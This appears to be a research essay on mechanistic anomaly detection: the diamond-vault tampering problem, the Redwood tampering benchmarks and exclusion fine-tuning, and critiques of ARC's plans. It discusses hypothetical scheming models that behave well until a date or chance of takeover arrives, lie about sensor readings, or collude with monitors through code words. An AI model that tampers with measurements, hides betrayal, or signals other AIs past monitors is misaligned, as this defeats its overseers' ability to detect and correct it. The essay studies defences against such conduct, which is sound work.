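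In the foiled theft, only d can account for a reading of 2, so the sub-explanation has to keep the link from d to s, which makes s equal to 2. The sub-explanation already includes the link from variation in s to the cameras' agreement, because the trusted data required it, so s² accounts for the whole product of 4. There is nothing left to drop, so the defence passes.

With tampering, n and d are 0 while t₁ and t₂ are both 2. To account for the readings, the sub-explanation has to keep the links from t₁ to c₁ and from t₂ to c₂. But it can drop the link between t₁ and t₂, which explains only 0.01% of the covariance on the trusted data. It then accounts for each reading but not for their agreement, so the rule flags the input.

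| Input | n | d | t₁ and t₂ | Product explained by n alone | Original rule | Least explained after the repair | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 4 | pass | 4 of 4 | pass |
| Foiled theft | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 of 4 | flag | 4 of 4 | pass |
| Tampering | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 of 4 | flag | 0 of 4 | flag |

### What the repair takes for granted

The result depends on the network computing s once and using it for both cameras. Another network could give identical readings without computing s, by adding n and d separately for each camera. The covariance on the trusted data would then come directly from n. As with tampering, a sub-explanation could add d to each reading and drop the claim that d makes the readings vary together, so the rule would flag the defence again.

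*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), a Redwood Research paper on the same problem, raises a similar worry. A network might handle unfamiliar inputs with entirely different machinery from what it uses on trusted ones. It would then have no shared computation of whether the diamond is still in the vault, and the two honest histories would have no step in common.

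The repair also assumes that the latest thing the sensors share is what people care about. Suppose both cameras send their pictures through one recorder. A hack of the recorder changes both readings through a single shared quantity, which enters the arithmetic exactly as d does, so the repaired rule passes it. The rule may also pass a glass copy of the diamond, because the cameras share the appearance of whatever is on the stand, and the copy looks right. The original test caught that swap because it also checked how the object got there.

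This is presumably one advantage of a pressure plate. A forger then has to match both the look and the weight of the diamond, and these agree in the copy only because somebody matched them. ARC expects the real world to offer a far richer set of relationships than two sensors do, which should make it easier to single out the diamond. I find this plausible, but choosing the sensors well requires some idea of what an attacker might do.

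The other gap is that a single input has no correlation of its own. My convention about which terms count works for a four-term sum, and ARC thinks something similar is possible for cumulant propagation. ARC does not know whether the idea extends to other kinds of explanation, and wrote that it was "just not sure" the repair would work.

### Exclusion fine-tuning

Roger and colleagues tried a practical method related to this idea. They built four sets of text examples in which several measurements are supposed to show whether some outcome occurred. In the set closest to the vault, each example is a short Python program that creates a vault with a diamond in it, and then a protector and a robber each run some code. The program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printout of the vault contains the word "Diamond". In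 one program, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness keeps the hardness measurement unchanged, and the protector has already rewritten the other two measurements so that they always look good.

The trusted programs use only 29 simple action templates, none of which leads to successful tampering. The untrusted programs add 76 harder ones. Some of these falsify all three measurements, and others leave the diamond in place after a sequence of actions that no trusted program contains. Roger and colleagues say that a detector should not flag these honest cases just because they are unfamiliar, so their benchmark tests for the same false alarm as the example of the foiled theft.

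Exclusion fine-tuning trains a language model to make four predictions about each program. Three predict the individual measurements, and the model learns these from all the programs. The fourth predicts whether all three measurements will look good. The model learns this from every program except the untrusted ones on which all three do look good, since those may contain successful tampering. On a new program, the fourth prediction serves as the tampering detector.

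To predict the individual measurements, the network has to track both the diamond and any signs of tampering. But in the programs that train the fourth prediction, three good measurements always mean the diamond is there. Training therefore doesn't push the network to connect signs of successful tampering to that prediction. As in ARC's repair, the network has to account for each sensor on unfamiliar inputs while learning from trusted inputs why the sensors agree.

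Roger and colleagues scored each detector by how often it rated a program with a real diamond above one with successful tampering, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Exclusion fine-tuning, using a model with 350 million parameters, scored 0.89 on the vault programs and was one of four methods that beat the simple baselines there. It did not work on the other three datasets, which consist of stories about an AI with a profit target, texts with altered properties, and functions that may or may not be correct.

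Even the good score may have had little to do with the idea behind the method. When the researchers trained with only the part of the method that leaves out the untrusted programs with three good measurements, the score was 0.90. Making the network account for the individual measurements on those programs, the step that corresponds to ARC's two extra conditions, therefore added nothing. The researchers also describe a network for which the method would fail. This network first predicts each measurement, allowing for tampering, and then checks whether all three predictions are good. The fourth prediction would then include tampering automatically, and exclusion would not remove it.

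So the experiment gives stronger evidence that a small network can separate unfamiliar honest cases from tampering than that the latest common cause distinguishes them. In a later post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, Redwood treated this task as part of the wider problem of getting good behaviour from a strong model when the training labels come from weaker ones. Redwood argued that detecting tampering is likely to be easier than the general problem because it has special structure that a method can exploit.

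### Nanobots on both sides

*Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (Hilton, 2025) points readers to three critical posts by David Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC. His post on mechanistic anomaly detection gives an extreme example of an unfamiliar defence. The trusted data contains no nanobots, but a robber builds a swarm of them to carry off the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's nanobots down, and the diamond falls back into place before it has left the vault.

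Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition will count this defence as a usual reason for the diamond staying in the vault and still count tampering as unusual. The battle relies on new physics and new machines, and the diamond even moved. A robber who loops the footage from an ordinary camera may do something far more familiar. If we measured anomalies by how much of the causal history is new, the honest defence could easily look more anomalous than the tampering.

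According to Matolcsi, his colleagues agreed that a method based only on trusted examples would raise false alarms in cases like this. He expected an alarm whenever a robber brought a somewhat different drill, while others thought the case would have to be much stranger. He was not sure this disagreement was meaningful, since nobody had an algorithm whose alarms they could count. One of ARC's researchers replied that false alarms were among the biggest objections, although Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve them.

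The latest common cause gives a reason to count the new defence as normal and a looped camera as an anomaly, as the owner wants. The battle, however strange, affects the sensors only through where the diamond ends up, while a looped camera bypasses the diamond. A defence can be novel in any number of ways and still count as normal if all the novelty comes before the point where the honest histories meet.

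A network that simulates physics seems quite likely to have such a point, because light reflects from the diamond in the same way whatever happened a minute earlier. A network made of many learned shortcuts might have no such point and go straight from "the defenders won" to a separate prediction for each sensor. Matolcsi's question has no good answer yet for that kind of network.

### Half-finished tampering

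ARC has another idea for telling honest defences from tampering, which is to look at what happens when an AI carries out only part of its plan. If it carries out half of an honest defence, the robber may get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree about whether it is there. If it carries out half of the tampering, one camera may show a diamond while the other shows an empty stand.

In the two-camera example, removing half of the defence either leaves it working, with readings of (2, 2), or makes it fail, with readings of (0, 0). Removing half of the tampering can leave t₁ = 2 and t₂ = 0, which gives readings of (2, 0). So the owner could ask the model to predict the readings for many incomplete versions of a plan, and reject the plan if any version makes the sensors disagree. The owner doesn't have to decide what counts as usual, because an entirely new defence can still fail in a consistent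 way.

Matolcsi calls this clever and thinks something like it may be useful in some cases, but he has four doubts. The first is that nobody knows how to do it in general. If the plan were in English, one could delete half the sentences. But an advanced AI might write its plans in a code people can't read, and then one could only make crude deletions or add noise to the AI's activations and see what comes out. He supports such experiments, but they don't need a heuristic explanation. The idea felt to him like something ARC added after noticing that the original proposal could not handle unfamiliar events.

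Another doubt is that nobody could try every subset of a plan's actions, since 40 actions have about a trillion subsets. This worries him least, because an efficient search might find the revealing ones.

The AI could also tamper indirectly, by hiring people or building a second AI to do it. If the AI carried out only half of such a plan, probably either no tampering would happen or the helpers would finish the job themselves, and the cameras would agree in both cases. One possible answer is to delete parts of the explanation, such as the claim that the helpers will reach the second camera, instead of parts of the plan. But Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An honest defence also succeeds partly because gravity is constant, and he has no idea whether the predicted pictures would still agree if someone deleted that claim from the explanation.

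Matolcsi's last doubt is about a robber who also tampers with cameras. The AI protects the diamond and both cameras. If we remove the actions that protect the diamond and the second camera, the robber takes the diamond, the first camera shows an empty stand, and the second shows the robber's fake picture. The cameras disagree, so the test rejects an honest plan. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledges this problem and has no solution. Roger and colleagues described it in 2023 and noted that a method that could separate the two cases might also make it possible to train an AI to protect its owner's measurements. I think this is the most damaging of his four doubts to the principle itself, because it is a counterexample even with perfect predictions and unlimited computation. Matolcsi is more troubled that nobody knows how to implement any of this.

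Experiments give some support to a simpler version. Roger and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activations of a network that predicts measurements. The classifier learned to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones on which the measurements disagreed, and they then used it on examples where all the measurements looked good. It scored 0.93 on the vault programs, better than exclusion fine-tuning, and was the best method on two of the other datasets. It did worse than the simplest baselines on the functions dataset, where the measurements are test results and an honest mistake can also make a function pass some tests and fail others.

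This classifier needs examples of tampering that went wrong, and an AI rewarded in training for good measurements will produce few of them. The researchers suggest that people could write such examples. They also suggest training a version of the AI with a weaker penalty for inconsistent measurements, in a setting where tampering does less harm.

### When it is acceptable to flag everything new

Another option is to accept the false alarms. ARC points out that an AI restricted to the usual mechanisms could still do superhuman work. It might protect the diamond in ways no human could understand, as long as the diamond kept appearing on camera for the same reason. How much the AI could do under this restriction would depend on how its reasoning is organised.

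People can also review what the detector flags. ARC thinks this may be enough to catch a model that turns on its developers, who could respond to an alarm by shutting the model down and retraining it on the flagged case. One kind of error is also often more harmful than the other. Roger and colleagues observe that rejecting correct code because it looks wrong does less harm than accepting faulty code because it looks right. They think it plausible that discarding a fixed percentage of the most suspicious cases would prevent tampering in practice. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, similarly suggest using detectors to flag anomalous training signals for people to investigate or discard.

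A review should also prevent the same false alarm from recurring, but adding the case to the trusted data is not enough. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the rule would keep flagging the new defence until it explained more than a thousandth of the trusted behaviour. The owner would do better to require every sub-explanation to cover the defences that reviewers have approved, as the scientists would do with known glider guns.

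This is a reasonable way to use an imperfect detector if alarms are rare and reviewing them can wait. If Matolcsi is right about the drills, alarms will not be rare. Review can't always wait either, because an owner who blocks every unfamiliar defence during a robbery may lose the diamond. ARC notes that a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe in some high-stakes situations, and that in others people may be unable to judge the cases they have flagged. It considers generalising to unfamiliar cases absolutely necessary for eliciting latent knowledge. If a reviewer can't tell from the evidence whether the diamond survived the nanobots, they learn nothing from an alarm that would have sounded either way.

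## A model that was scheming all along: when the definition is too coarse

A new defence sets off a false alarm because π describes the trusted cases too narrowly. But π can also be so broad that it covers a betrayal. This is the danger with a scheming model, which behaves well in training to serve a hidden goal.

In an example from ARC's 2022 proposal, developers train a network to predict videos but end up with one that chooses whichever outputs it expects to lead to the most paperclips. During training it concludes that it has to predict accurately to survive, so it does. After deployment it concludes that false predictions would lead to more paperclips by helping a robot rebellion, so it starts making them. "It does whatever leads to the most paperclips" is a true explanation of its behaviour on the trusted data, but it also explains the false predictions, so they don't look anomalous.

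### A check that always came out the same way

Filan put a simpler version to Xu in their interview. Suppose a model makes the same plan every day, to behave well until day 50 and then take over. It checks the date and acts accordingly. If training ends on day 40, the model will not have misbehaved during training, and when it takes over on day 50, it will be following the same procedure as before.

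Xu replied that any explanation of the good behaviour has to account for the date check. The model contains an instruction to take over, and the only reason it doesn't do so in training is that the date is always before day 50. The explanation therefore includes the claim that the date is before day 50, which is false on day 50. A detector can detect this without information about what the model does next.

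Xu acknowledged that many harmless things are also constant in training. A model that has only seen dates up to 2023 would set off the alarm the first time it saw one from 2024. Filan also doubted that a looser standard would help. Someone learning chess has to think about tempo and position for the first time, although in a broad sense they are reasoning as they always have. A standard broad enough to pass the chess player may also pass a model that has been scheming all along and waiting for an opportunity. Xu called this "extremely valid" and gave a similar example in which a meteor is approaching. One AI improvises a way to deflect it and another uses the distraction to start a rebellion, but both are responding creatively to something new.

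### What varies and what stays fixed

Christiano proposes looking at what explains the variation in the outputs. Honest and false predictions may use the same parts of the model. But on the trusted data, the predictions differ because the model's beliefs about the videos differ, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. In the betrayal, they depend on which falsehood is most useful, and perhaps on its decision about whether to be honest.

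A hypothetical model makes this easier to check. People ask it whether the diamond is safe. It has a belief about this, b, and it also estimates p, the chance that a lie would let it take control. A successful lie is worth 10 to the model, a failed lie costs it 1, and the truth is worth 0. It therefore lies when

10p − (1 − p) > 0,

that is, when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. On the trusted data p is never above 1%, so the answer always matches b.

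On a new input the diamond is gone and p is 50%. A lie is now worth 4.5, so the model answers "safe". The sub-explanation that holds the decision fixed at "tell the truth" explains every trusted answer, but on this input it predicts the answer "gone". This sub-explanation is admissible and it has failed, so the tolerance rule flags the input.

In the comments on ARC's proposal, Vikrant Varma objected that a schemer's deceptive reasoning helps cause its good outputs in training, so the explanation π would include it. Christiano agreed that a good explanation would include the model's deliberation about whether to lie. But a part of π can replace the outcome of that deliberation with its average on the trusted data without changing the trusted behaviour.

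This works in the example, though the distinction between beliefs and strategy is less sharp than it sounds, because the model's estimate of p is also a belief. If π included only the claim that the answers vary with the model's beliefs, it would cover the betrayal, since a change in belief caused it. π has to include the more specific claim that the answers vary with the model's beliefs about the diamond.

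Erik Jenner grants that the good behaviour and the takeover share a reason, since the model is pursuing its own ends in both. But that reason doesn't explain any particular output until we add why the output serves those ends. He hopes that a good enough explanation would have to mention whether the model believes it can currently take over. In the example, honest answers serve the model's goal because p is low, but p is not low on the new input.

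Jenner applies similar reasoning to AI models that monitor one another. Suppose that they all secretly want to stage a coup, but a monitor usually reports bad behaviour because developers have trained it on fake coups. This monitoring fails if one model can signal to another that a coup is real, using a code word that only an AI would know. On trusted data, the monitor reports that all is well because it has seen nothing wrong. During the coup, it gives the same report because it has seen the code word. The explanation "it says whatever helps the AIs" fits both reports, and only a more detailed explanation distinguishes them. Jenner finds it scary that the trusted data here already comes from scheming models, and he would rely on the method alone only if he were highly confident in it.

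The same problem can arise without a hidden goal. ARC describes an honest predictor that suspects it is in a simulation whose creators want to influence it. It predicts well in ordinary conditions, but at key moments it expects the creators to interfere, and its predictions change. "It predicts what it expects to see" is true in both cases, so π has to include the predictor's estimate of the chance of interference to distinguish them.

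Xu's and Christiano's tests can give different results when a belief has changed without affecting the output. Suppose p rises to 5%, well above anything in the trusted data but too low to make lying worthwhile. If π includes the claim that p is at most 1%, that claim is now false, so Xu's test flags an honest answer. Christiano's test holds p at its trusted average, which still predicts the right answer, so the input passes. Christiano's test should therefore raise fewer alarms about the date, because most answers don't depend on the year.

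However, the rule does flag some correct answers. Suppose a model's trusted data all come from 2023, and in February 2024 it is asked the age of someone born in January 2000. The model correctly answers 24, but the prediction with the year held at 2023 is 23, so the rule flags the answer. Like p, the year is a belief that barely varied on the trusted data and now has a new value that changes the output. We can tell that only p is dangerous because we know what p stands for, but the detector doesn't have that information.

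### Whether there has to be a line

Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, is unsure that any such answer will work. If "the usual reasons" are defined narrowly, the detector will keep flagging harmless novelty. If they are defined broadly, a schemer that betrays its users is acting for its usual reason, since it has always done whatever was useful for gaining power in the long term. He allows that some definition might catch betrayals without too many false alarms, but he never understood why ARC believes that one has to exist.

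This puts the burden of proof on ARC without giving a counterexample, which seems fair. The hypothetical model does have a suitable line between its beliefs about the diamond and its beliefs about its chances of taking over. But the example of the year suggests that a detector could not find this line from the structure alone. ARC can tolerate some false alarms because people can review them. However, nobody has measured how often harmless beliefs take new values that matter.

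Matolcsi adds that a scheming model may already have carried out small, invisible acts of subversion in training, so the final betrayal is not wholly unprecedented. Suppose 1% of the trusted answers were lies that nobody noticed. The sub-explanation with honesty held fixed then explains only 99% of the trusted behaviour, so with a tolerance of 0.1% it is no longer admissible. Every admissible sub-explanation has to include most of the lying. If π treats all lies as one mechanism, the betrayal passes the test.

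If the hidden lies made up only 0.01% of the answers, the rule would still work. It would also work at the higher rate if the owner raised the tolerance to 2%, but then it would flag every honest mechanism that explains less than 2% of the behaviour. The owner can't choose a good tolerance without knowing how common the lies were, and the owner couldn't see them. Another solution is for π to divide its mechanisms finely enough to separate petty lies from takeovers, so that a part of π can keep one and omit the other.

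### What the search would choose to explain

So the result depends on what π contains. Each of these explanations fits all the honest answers in the hypothetical model's trusted data:

| Reference explanation | Does it account for the betrayal? |
|---|---|
| The model's answers look good. | yes |
| The model gives the answer that best serves its goal. | yes |
| The model reports its belief about the diamond. | no |
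| The model reports its belief because a lie would probably fail. | no |

The third explanation detects the betrayal even though it leaves out the hidden goal. So π doesn't need to include scheming, provided that it traces each answer back to b and doesn't stop at the fact that the answers look good. Adding detail can even make an explanation worse, since the second one includes the goal but fails to detect the betrayal.

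Nobody would write π by hand for a large network, so ARC's plan in 2025 was to run an automatic search alongside training, using some percentage of the compute needed to train the model. The search would optimize a score for the quality of the explanation. Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January of that year, thought the plan was most likely to fail on empirical regularities, which are facts that a model has absorbed from its training data. These raise the problem of capacity allocation, or deciding what the search should use its limited compute on. He considered that problem crucial and extremely hard.

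Some facts aren't worth explaining, such as why a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason lies in world history, not in the network, so in π this is a brute fact about the training data. But if the search may also treat "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact, it will produce the first explanation in the table. Matolcsi thought the search should instead break this down into the claims that the model wants power and that appearing nice in tests helps it get power.

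Rewarding the search for deeper explanations creates the opposite problem. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search that always favors the deeper explanation might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never used, before reaching anything to do with deception.

A commenter who defended ARC's plan replied that training already solves a similar problem. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, leads a network to memorise "Obama" but to derive facts about falling fruit from something more general, without anyone specifying which to do. On this view, a score that worked in parallel with training would count as basic only what is basic in the network. A schemer's good behaviour results from a calculation, so the search would explain it instead of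 counting it as basic.

Matolcsi was not persuaded, because training only has to learn what improves performance, while the search has to explain scheming even where it doesn't affect performance, without putting effort into the countless other things that don't affect it either. The third explanation in the table weakens this objection, because a search that traced the answers to b would not need to find the scheming. But something would still have to make the search go back as far as b and stop before "whatever best serves its goal".

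### ARC's answer in 2026

In 2026 someone, almost certainly Christiano, replied to Matolcsi's post that ARC's plan had changed and no longer seemed to need "anything like capacity allocation". The writer mentions being back at ARC, where Christiano had returned that August. The writer also contrasts learning about the data with "testing computational machinery", a phrase Christiano uses for the same distinction in *Returning to ARC*.

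According to the reply, ARC used to think that π might have to treat even some logical facts as brute facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. This was worrying, because then "the model tells the truth" might count as a brute fact too. ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, it should be possible to work out from a chess model's computation how much losing its queen reduces its chance of beating a given opponent, more accurately than by playing out a set of games.

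In place of a single estimator, ARC now imagines a family of them,

Gₘ(X | π),

where X is the quantity to estimate and m is the computing budget. For a network with random weights, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for one π of about the same size that captures all the structure training has put there. With this π, the estimators should answer typical questions about the network. A question that takes n extra bits to specify may need about n extra bits of advice.

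The search therefore no longer selects which behaviours to explain. π covers all the learned structure, and the estimator handles the endless unstructured details, more of which it can work out as m grows. If a model contains machinery for scheming, π has to include it, whether or not that machinery affects performance on the trusted data.

Capacity allocation still matters only when ARC decides which facts about a model's environment to learn. The model's success may depend on such facts, for example what people tend to ask. ARC wants roughly the facts that the model itself has learned, and it prefers simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack." The claim "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model, so it should not count as a basic fact about the data.

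Even an exhaustive search might miss mechanisms hidden in the finished weights. In his overview for ARC, Winer writes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a network's weights could hide a scheme in this way, studying them after training would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to record each piece of structure as training adds it. Matolcsi had noted a practical drawback: an AI company may only be retraining a model it built years earlier. ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

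The new plan seems to answer the objection that π would leave scheming out, but it is much more ambitious. Christiano concedes this, but argues that the plan moves the difficulty to earlier steps and makes the rest more plausible. Those earlier steps are far from complete. Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and Christiano said in August 2026 that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

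An exhaustive π also makes the common-goal objection more serious. If π contains everything the model can do, the whole of π explains both the betrayal and the honest answers. Someone still has to specify which part of π is the usual reason, or ask a question that doesn't mention reasons.

### A slow model that people trust

Safe distillation takes the second approach. Matolcsi describes it as a simpler problem that ARC often studied because it is so hard to define an anomaly. People trust a model, T, but it is very slow because it reasons at length before each answer. Developers train a smarter model, U, to do the same tasks quickly, and they worry that U is a schemer. An anomaly is now any case in which U acts differently from how T would. The detector has to find these cases in about the time that U takes to run, so it can't run T and compare.

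With this definition, the schemer's motives don't matter, and neither does whether U had told small lies before. For the hypothetical model, T would eventually work out that the diamond is gone, but U answers "safe", and that disagreement is the anomaly. The drawback is that people need a T that can match U given enough time and that stays trustworthy through very long deliberation.

It might be possible to detect disagreement without running T. U has learned to solve the same problems, so T's answer is probably represented somewhere inside U even when U gives a different one. ARC's rough idea was to look for circuits in U that do the same job as steps in T's reasoning, and read T's answer off those circuits. ARC also hoped that T could help with capacity allocation. T would judge whether U's actions are catastrophic, and ARC would work backwards from that judgement to the parts of U that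 matter. Matolcsi writes that nobody had a concrete plan for doing so.

His example against correspondences comes from chess. Let U be a strong chess-playing network, and let T be minimax, an algorithm that finds the best move by following every possible line of play to the end of the game. T would take far too long to run, but what it computes is well understood. U and T often choose the same move. U presumably does so by recognising patterns in the position, which T does not do, so there may be no part of U that corresponds to a part of T. It is then unclear how anyone could explain why they agree, or notice when U plays a bad move on purpose.

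Matolcsi thinks realistic cases are about as bad. If U answers at once and T writes a long chain of thought, it is hard to see which parts of the two processes would correspond. If both can search the web or consult people, an explanation of why they agree has to include facts about the web and people.

The example is a convincing argument against matching the two models part by part, but a weaker one against detection as such. Suppose U rates the possible moves and normally plays the one it rates highest. When it loses on purpose, it plays a lower-rated move, and a detector could pick this up without any information about minimax. But that detector treats "U plays the move it rates highest" as the usual mechanism, so it relies on the idea of a reason that safe distillation was supposed to avoid. It would also miss an unintentional mistake, in which U plays its top-rated move and T would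 have played another.

Christiano gave a more recent answer in the comments on *Returning to ARC*, where someone asked how an explanation could reveal that a chess model had decided not to play well. He replied that the word "trying" would never appear in the output. Instead, people would ask for the model's chance of winning, and the estimate would be lower in games where it wasn't trying, because π has to capture how trying makes a win more likely. This approach doesn't require matching parts or identifying a usual reason. A new style of play that was just as good would leave the estimate unchanged, so novelty alone would not raise an alarm.

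For a takeover, people would ask how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated. Christiano expects this probability to jump when the model starts its attempt, whatever goal it has had all along. The exception is a takeover that would leave nothing for investigators to notice. People could instead ask what they would find if they shut down every AI and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks being able to answer such questions would achieve most of what people want, but that it is "far from bulletproof". He says the method will still have to refer at some point to the causes of what people observe, a part that ARC has left largely undeveloped.

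## Primes and numbers that imitate them: one reason or two?

In the vault example, people may disagree about which mechanism is the usual one, but a foiled theft and a doctored camera are clearly different mechanisms. In Christiano's hardest example for the approach, which comes from number theory, it is unclear whether there are two mechanisms or one. The mathematics is exact, so any remaining vagueness comes from the idea of a mechanism.

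### A test with a few false passes

The Fermat primality test is a quick check of whether a whole number n is prime. Pick a smaller whole number a, raise it to the power n, and divide by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes for that a. In symbols, n passes if

aⁿ ≡ a (mod n),

where "mod n" means that we compare only the remainders after division by n. For example, 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, so 7 passes for a = 2. Dividing 2¹⁵ by 15 leaves 8, so 15 fails.

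In 1640, Pierre de Fermat stated the theorem behind the test, which is that a prime passes for every a. A number that fails therefore cannot be prime. The test does not require the factors of n, and it is fast because a computer can compute aⁿ by repeated squaring.

Some composite numbers (products of smaller numbers) pass for some values of a. For instance, 341 = 11 × 31 passes for a = 2 but fails for a = 3. Trying a second or third random a usually exposes such numbers. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which pass for every a. Only 43 of them are below a million, compared with 78,498 primes, although mathematicians proved in 1994 that there are infinitely many.

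The smallest such number is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. If 3 divides a, then a⁵⁶¹ and a both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 3. If 3 doesn't divide a, Fermat's theorem implies that a² leaves a remainder of 1. Since 2 divides 560, a⁵⁶⁰ is a power of a² and also leaves 1, so a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. The same argument works for 11 and 17, because 10 and 16 also divide 560. So 561 passes because a⁵⁶¹ − a is always a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and therefore of 561.

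### Counting the reasons

This argument works for other numbers too. A number n greater than 1 passes for every a exactly when it meets two conditions:

- n has no repeated prime factor.
- p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime p that divides n.

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the post in which Christiano presents the example, gives only the condition that p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime factor p of n. The condition that n has no repeated prime factors is also necessary. For example, 9 meets the first condition, since 2 divides 8, but it fails the test for a = 2. Every prime n meets both conditions, because its only prime factor is n itself, which appears once, and n − 1 divides n − 1.

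Suppose the trusted data consists of primes and the new input is 561. If the reference explanation π is that numbers pass because they meet the two conditions, π accounts for 561 completely. If π is instead that numbers pass because they have a single prime factor, π accounts for every prime but not for 561, so the test raises an alarm.

We could also divide the numbers more finely. Whenever 6k + 1, 12k + 1 and 18k + 1 are all prime, their product is a Carmichael number. With k = 1 this gives 1729 = 7 × 13 × 19, but no k gives 561.

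| How π describes the numbers that pass | Mechanisms | Does 561 pass for the same reason as a prime? |
|---|---|---|
| They meet the two conditions | 1 | yes |
| They are prime, or they are Carmichael numbers | 2 | no |
| They are prime, or they come from the formula with k, or they are other Carmichael numbers | 3 | no |

All three descriptions are correct. The tolerance rule doesn't determine which to use, because it assumes a division into mechanisms. If Carmichael numbers appeared in the trusted data at their natural rate below a million, they would make up about 0.05% of the numbers that pass. With a tolerance of 0.1%, a sub-explanation could leave them out, but only if π lists them separately.

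The example of the glider that survived its crashes suggested that different kinds count as one reason when a single argument covers them all. By that principle, primes and Carmichael numbers count as one reason. That is wrong for someone who wanted primes, so the principle needs at least some refinement.

Christiano argues that there are two mechanisms. A prime meets the condition about p − 1 automatically because it has only one prime factor, whereas in a Carmichael number p − 1 and n − 1 are both highly divisible and "a bunch of favorable coincidences ...". We can think of the test as checking for signs of factors, which happen to cancel out in a Carmichael number. The argument seems right for 561, where three separate divisions all have to work, but it is less convincing for 1729, where the formula with k guarantees that they do.

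Christiano's better argument is that π has to explain how often the behaviour occurs. Among numbers near N, about one in ln N passes the test, and he knows of no way to show this without first showing that primes are that common. The two conditions don't give a rate by themselves. To count the numbers that meet them, we would count the primes and add the Carmichael numbers. So the two conditions explain why a particular number passes, but the density of primes explains why numbers pass so often.

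This is a good reason to prefer the description with two mechanisms, but it depends on what mathematicians know. If somebody derived the rate directly from the two conditions, the two mechanisms would count as one, even though 561 and the test would be unchanged. Christiano can't settle whether there are one or two without a formal definition of "distinct mechanisms". He acknowledges that he may have mischaracterised the example, and that there may be a precise sense in which honest footage and tampering are distinct mechanisms but primes and Carmichael numbers are not.

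### Different, but hard to tell apart

Even if we agree that there are two mechanisms, a detector still has to determine which one produced a given output. Factoring n would show which, but that can take far longer than running the test, and a detector is useful only if it can tell the mechanisms apart in a reasonable time.

Suppose instead that the vault's predictor resembles the Fermat test. It predicts good footage for plans that keep the diamond safe (the primes) and for a few plans that tamper with the cameras (the Carmichael numbers), and nothing in its computation shows which is which. Tampering would be very rare among random plans, but the owner searches for plans that also meet other requirements. No prime above 500 is a multiple of 3, so someone who used the Fermat test to search for one would get 561, a Carmichael number. The owner could make a similar request unknowingly, because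 they may not know that no honest plan can save the diamond.

If no efficient procedure could separate the two kinds of plan, most other approaches would fail along with anomaly detection. ARC points out that even perfect labels for arbitrarily complex situations would not help, because training can't produce a model that does what no efficient procedure can do. Understanding the predictor would not help either, because the AI would be tampering with the cameras without, in any ordinary sense, knowing it. Christiano finds this situation extremely weird, but he is unwilling to define it as something other than an alignment failure, since the AI could still disempower people.

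A fast procedure does exist for numbers. The Miller–Rabin test uses the fact that 1 has only two square roots modulo a prime. If n is prime and x² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, then n divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1). A prime that divides a product divides one of its factors, so x must be 1 or −1 modulo n, where −1 is the same as n − 1. Modulo a composite number, 1 usually has other square roots too.

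To test 561 with a = 2, write 560 as 16 × 35. Then calculate 2³⁵ and keep squaring:

| Power | 2³⁵ | 2⁷⁰ | 2¹⁴⁰ | 2²⁸⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder modulo 561 | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 |

The square of 67 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, but 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 can't be prime. For the prime 13, the corresponding remainders are 8, 12 and 1, and 12 is equivalent to −1 modulo 13. The calculation for 561 also shows its factors, because 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561, with 3 and 11 dividing 66 and 17 dividing 68.

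For any odd composite number, at least three quarters of the possible values of a show in this way that it is composite, so testing ten random values misses it less than once in a million times.

### Why the Fermat test does not supply the better one

The two tests are very similar. One common way to calculate 2⁵⁶¹ goes through 2³⁵, 2⁷⁰, 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰, so the telltale 67 followed by 1 already appears inside the Fermat test. A detector could catch 561 by checking every intermediate value whose square leaves 1. But the usual reason that primes pass doesn't involve square roots of 1, so nothing in π would suggest this check. Another method multiplies 2¹, 2¹⁶, 2³² and 2⁵¹², and 67 never appears.

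Mathematicians were in this position until the 1970s, when they found the stronger tests. A general method for turning the Fermat test into a stronger one, without using any facts about numbers, would have to rediscover something fundamental about primes. The stronger tests are also somewhat more complicated, so a training process that finds the Fermat test may not find them.

ARC hopes that one could describe a stronger test as a small change to the weaker Fermat test, for example by specifying which parts to randomise. If that description were shorter than the Fermat test itself, finding the change might be no harder than finding the Fermat test was.

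Determinants offer an example of such a change. To calculate the determinant of a square matrix, you add and subtract certain products of its entries. The result can be 0 because every product contains a zero, or because non-zero products cancel, as in 1 × 4 − 2 × 2. You can tell the two apart by replacing the non-zero entries with random numbers and recalculating. The result will still be 0 if every product contains a zero, but almost never if non-zero products had cancelled. Nobody in ARC's discussion had an equally mechanical change for the Fermat test.

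### Two meanings of "distinguishable"

Joe Benton, in a comment collected in *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, pointed out that people could mean two things when they call a model's mechanisms distinguishable:

- An efficient algorithm exists that takes an input and outputs which mechanism the model uses on it.
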